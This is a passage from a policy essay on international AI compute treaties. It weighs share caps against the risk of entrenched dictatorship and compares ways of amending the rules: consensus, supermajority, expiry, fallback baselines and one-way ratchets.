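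A share cap could make a dictatorship harder to remove, even though it does not guarantee any state a minimum share or forbid others to interfere in its affairs. Finnveden and colleagues list several things that have ended or changed regimes, including foreign intervention, the leader's death, and revolts by soldiers or officials. AI might prevent the revolts. Better medicine might keep the leader alive, or an AI might succeed the leader. If the cap also ensured that no outside power was strong enough to intervene, little would be left that could change the regime.

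Whether this makes the cap worse than having none depends partly on how one weighs the average outcome against the worst one. Suppose that without a cap there is a 20% chance that a dictator takes everything, while with a 30% cap a dictator is certain to keep 30% forever. On average, 20% of the world's resources end up under dictatorship without the cap and 30% with it. Someone who cares only about the average should reject the cap, while someone who most wants to avoid a worldwide dictatorship should accept it. This comparison understates the case for the cap if the capped dictatorship might reform, or if a democracy that won everything might become autocratic, as Forethought fears.

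The parties could add protections for individuals. *Contra AI 2040* mentions that Plan A's epilogue includes universal rights, and a treaty could guarantee a right to emigrate. It could also limit how much military AI one person may command. But inspectors would find it much harder to check compliance with these rules than to count chips, and an autocrat would be least willing to accept the rules that threatened his position.

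### Designs between the extremes

A plan can cover inspection in detail without specifying how the parties will make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no actual decision procedures and therefore contains "only half of a deal". Aarne and Petrie discuss such procedures in an appendix on how states could update the rules built into AI chips. Most of their options would also work for updating the text of a treaty.

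The basic design requires consensus, so a small set of major states or blocs must all sign each change. Smaller states could share one signature. Requiring every signature makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. But a new restriction passes only if the member least worried about the danger agrees, and each additional signatory slows decisions.

**Supermajority.** The parties could instead require a certain fraction of the votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, because the others could otherwise write rules that slow the particular chips or models a state relies on. If votes followed shares of compute and a cap kept every state at or below 30%, a two-thirds rule would give no state a veto, but a three-quarters rule would give one to any state with more than 25%.

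The rules could expire unless the parties renew them. The first versions might last only a month, so that the parties could fix faults quickly. If some of the parties could extend the old rules during a deadlock, a state could agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Chips could prove which version they were running, though a state could hide some of its chips by claiming they had been lost in transit. Signing devices might also be built to approve only one version for any period.

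When rules expire, chips could fall back to a restrictive baseline of permissions instead of shutting down. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, because it would always allow small computations. The baseline would make deadlock less harmful, but they expect it to be technically very hard at first. They also doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

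A ratchet allows changes in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie find it easiest to build one that lets rules become only more permissive, since owners can decline any update that restricts them. But owners could then also decline updates that repair security flaws. A share cap would need the opposite kind of ratchet, which lets rules become only stricter. If the limit could rise from 30% to 40% but never come back down, one careless vote would permanently weaken the cap.

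The table tests these designs, and a cap that nobody can change, against three events.

| Design | A state splits in two | A new measure is needed | One member blocks every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | The treaty still lists the old state | The cap keeps counting the old measure | No effect |
| Consensus | Both successors may claim a veto | The leader on the new measure can refuse | The old rules stay |
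| Supermajority | The successors can divide the old votes | It passes with enough votes | The others outvote it |
| Expiry | The next renewal can admit both | Each renewal is a chance to add it | The rules lapse unless others can extend them |
| Baseline | The baseline applies until they settle the matter | The baseline may not cover it | Everyone falls back to the baseline |
| Tightening only | Both can join, but a later reunion may breach the cap | Members can add it but not drop the old one | Depends on the voting rule |

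A state's breakup is easiest to handle if its successors share its vote instead of each getting a full one. Suppose a state with 28% of the world's compute and one of five signatures breaks into successors with 18% and 10%. If each successor gets a full signature, there are six vetoes, and other governments might split on paper to gain an extra one. If the successors divide the original vote in proportion to their compute, the total number of votes stays the same. The parties would also have to cancel the old signing key, or whichever successor physically held it could keep acting for both.

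States have managed such a change before. The Soviet Union signed START in July 1991 and broke up that December, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In May 1992 all four became parties to the treaty, and all but Russia agreed to give up the weapons. This worked because everyone involved was willing to sign, and a single holdout could have delayed it.

Requiring consensus is a bigger problem when the treaty needs a new measure. Suppose one state has 5% of the compute that the treaty counts but 60% of a new type of processor that the treaty doesn't count. That state has the most to lose from counting the new processors, and it can veto the change. A supermajority could overrule it, but could also adopt a measure designed to penalize an unpopular member that had done nothing dangerous.

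### A fixed principle and adjustable numbers

Article 79(3) protects the *principles* of democracy and the rule of law, but leaves Germany free to change its voting system or reorganise its courts. A cap could be divided in the same way. The permanent part would bar any actor from acquiring the means to overpower all the others combined. The percentage, the measures and the list of actors would be open to amendment.

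The permanent part would still need a numerical limit, or a majority could raise the cap to 90% and claim to respect the principle. One half is a natural choice, since the other parties might not be able to restrain a leader with more than that, even if they cooperated perfectly. Below that limit, the parties could adjust the working cap of 30% as they learned how well they cooperated.

Lowering the cap should be easier than raising it, because a cap that is too high could let one actor become dominant, while one that is too low only wastes some capacity until the parties correct it. The treaty might require two-thirds of the votes to lower the cap and four-fifths to raise it, with a two-year delay before any increase. If votes were allocated in proportion to compute, any state with more than 20% of the compute could veto an increase. That would be tolerable, since the existing cap would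 still apply to everyone.

The measures, like the aggregation rule, would have to be as hard to loosen as the percentage is to raise. Otherwise, a majority could exempt its own chips from the count. The treaty could require a review of the measures every five years and keep the existing ones in force if the parties couldn't agree on changes. Any change that reduced what counted would need the higher majority.

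Someone would also have to decide whether a change violated the permanent principle. Finnveden and colleagues' stored AI systems could advise on what the drafters meant, but states would have to trust whoever trained them. A court would be more familiar, though judges can undo the limit they are supposed to protect, as they did in Honduras. Each bloc could appoint some of the judges for a single long term, so no member could quickly replace a majority.
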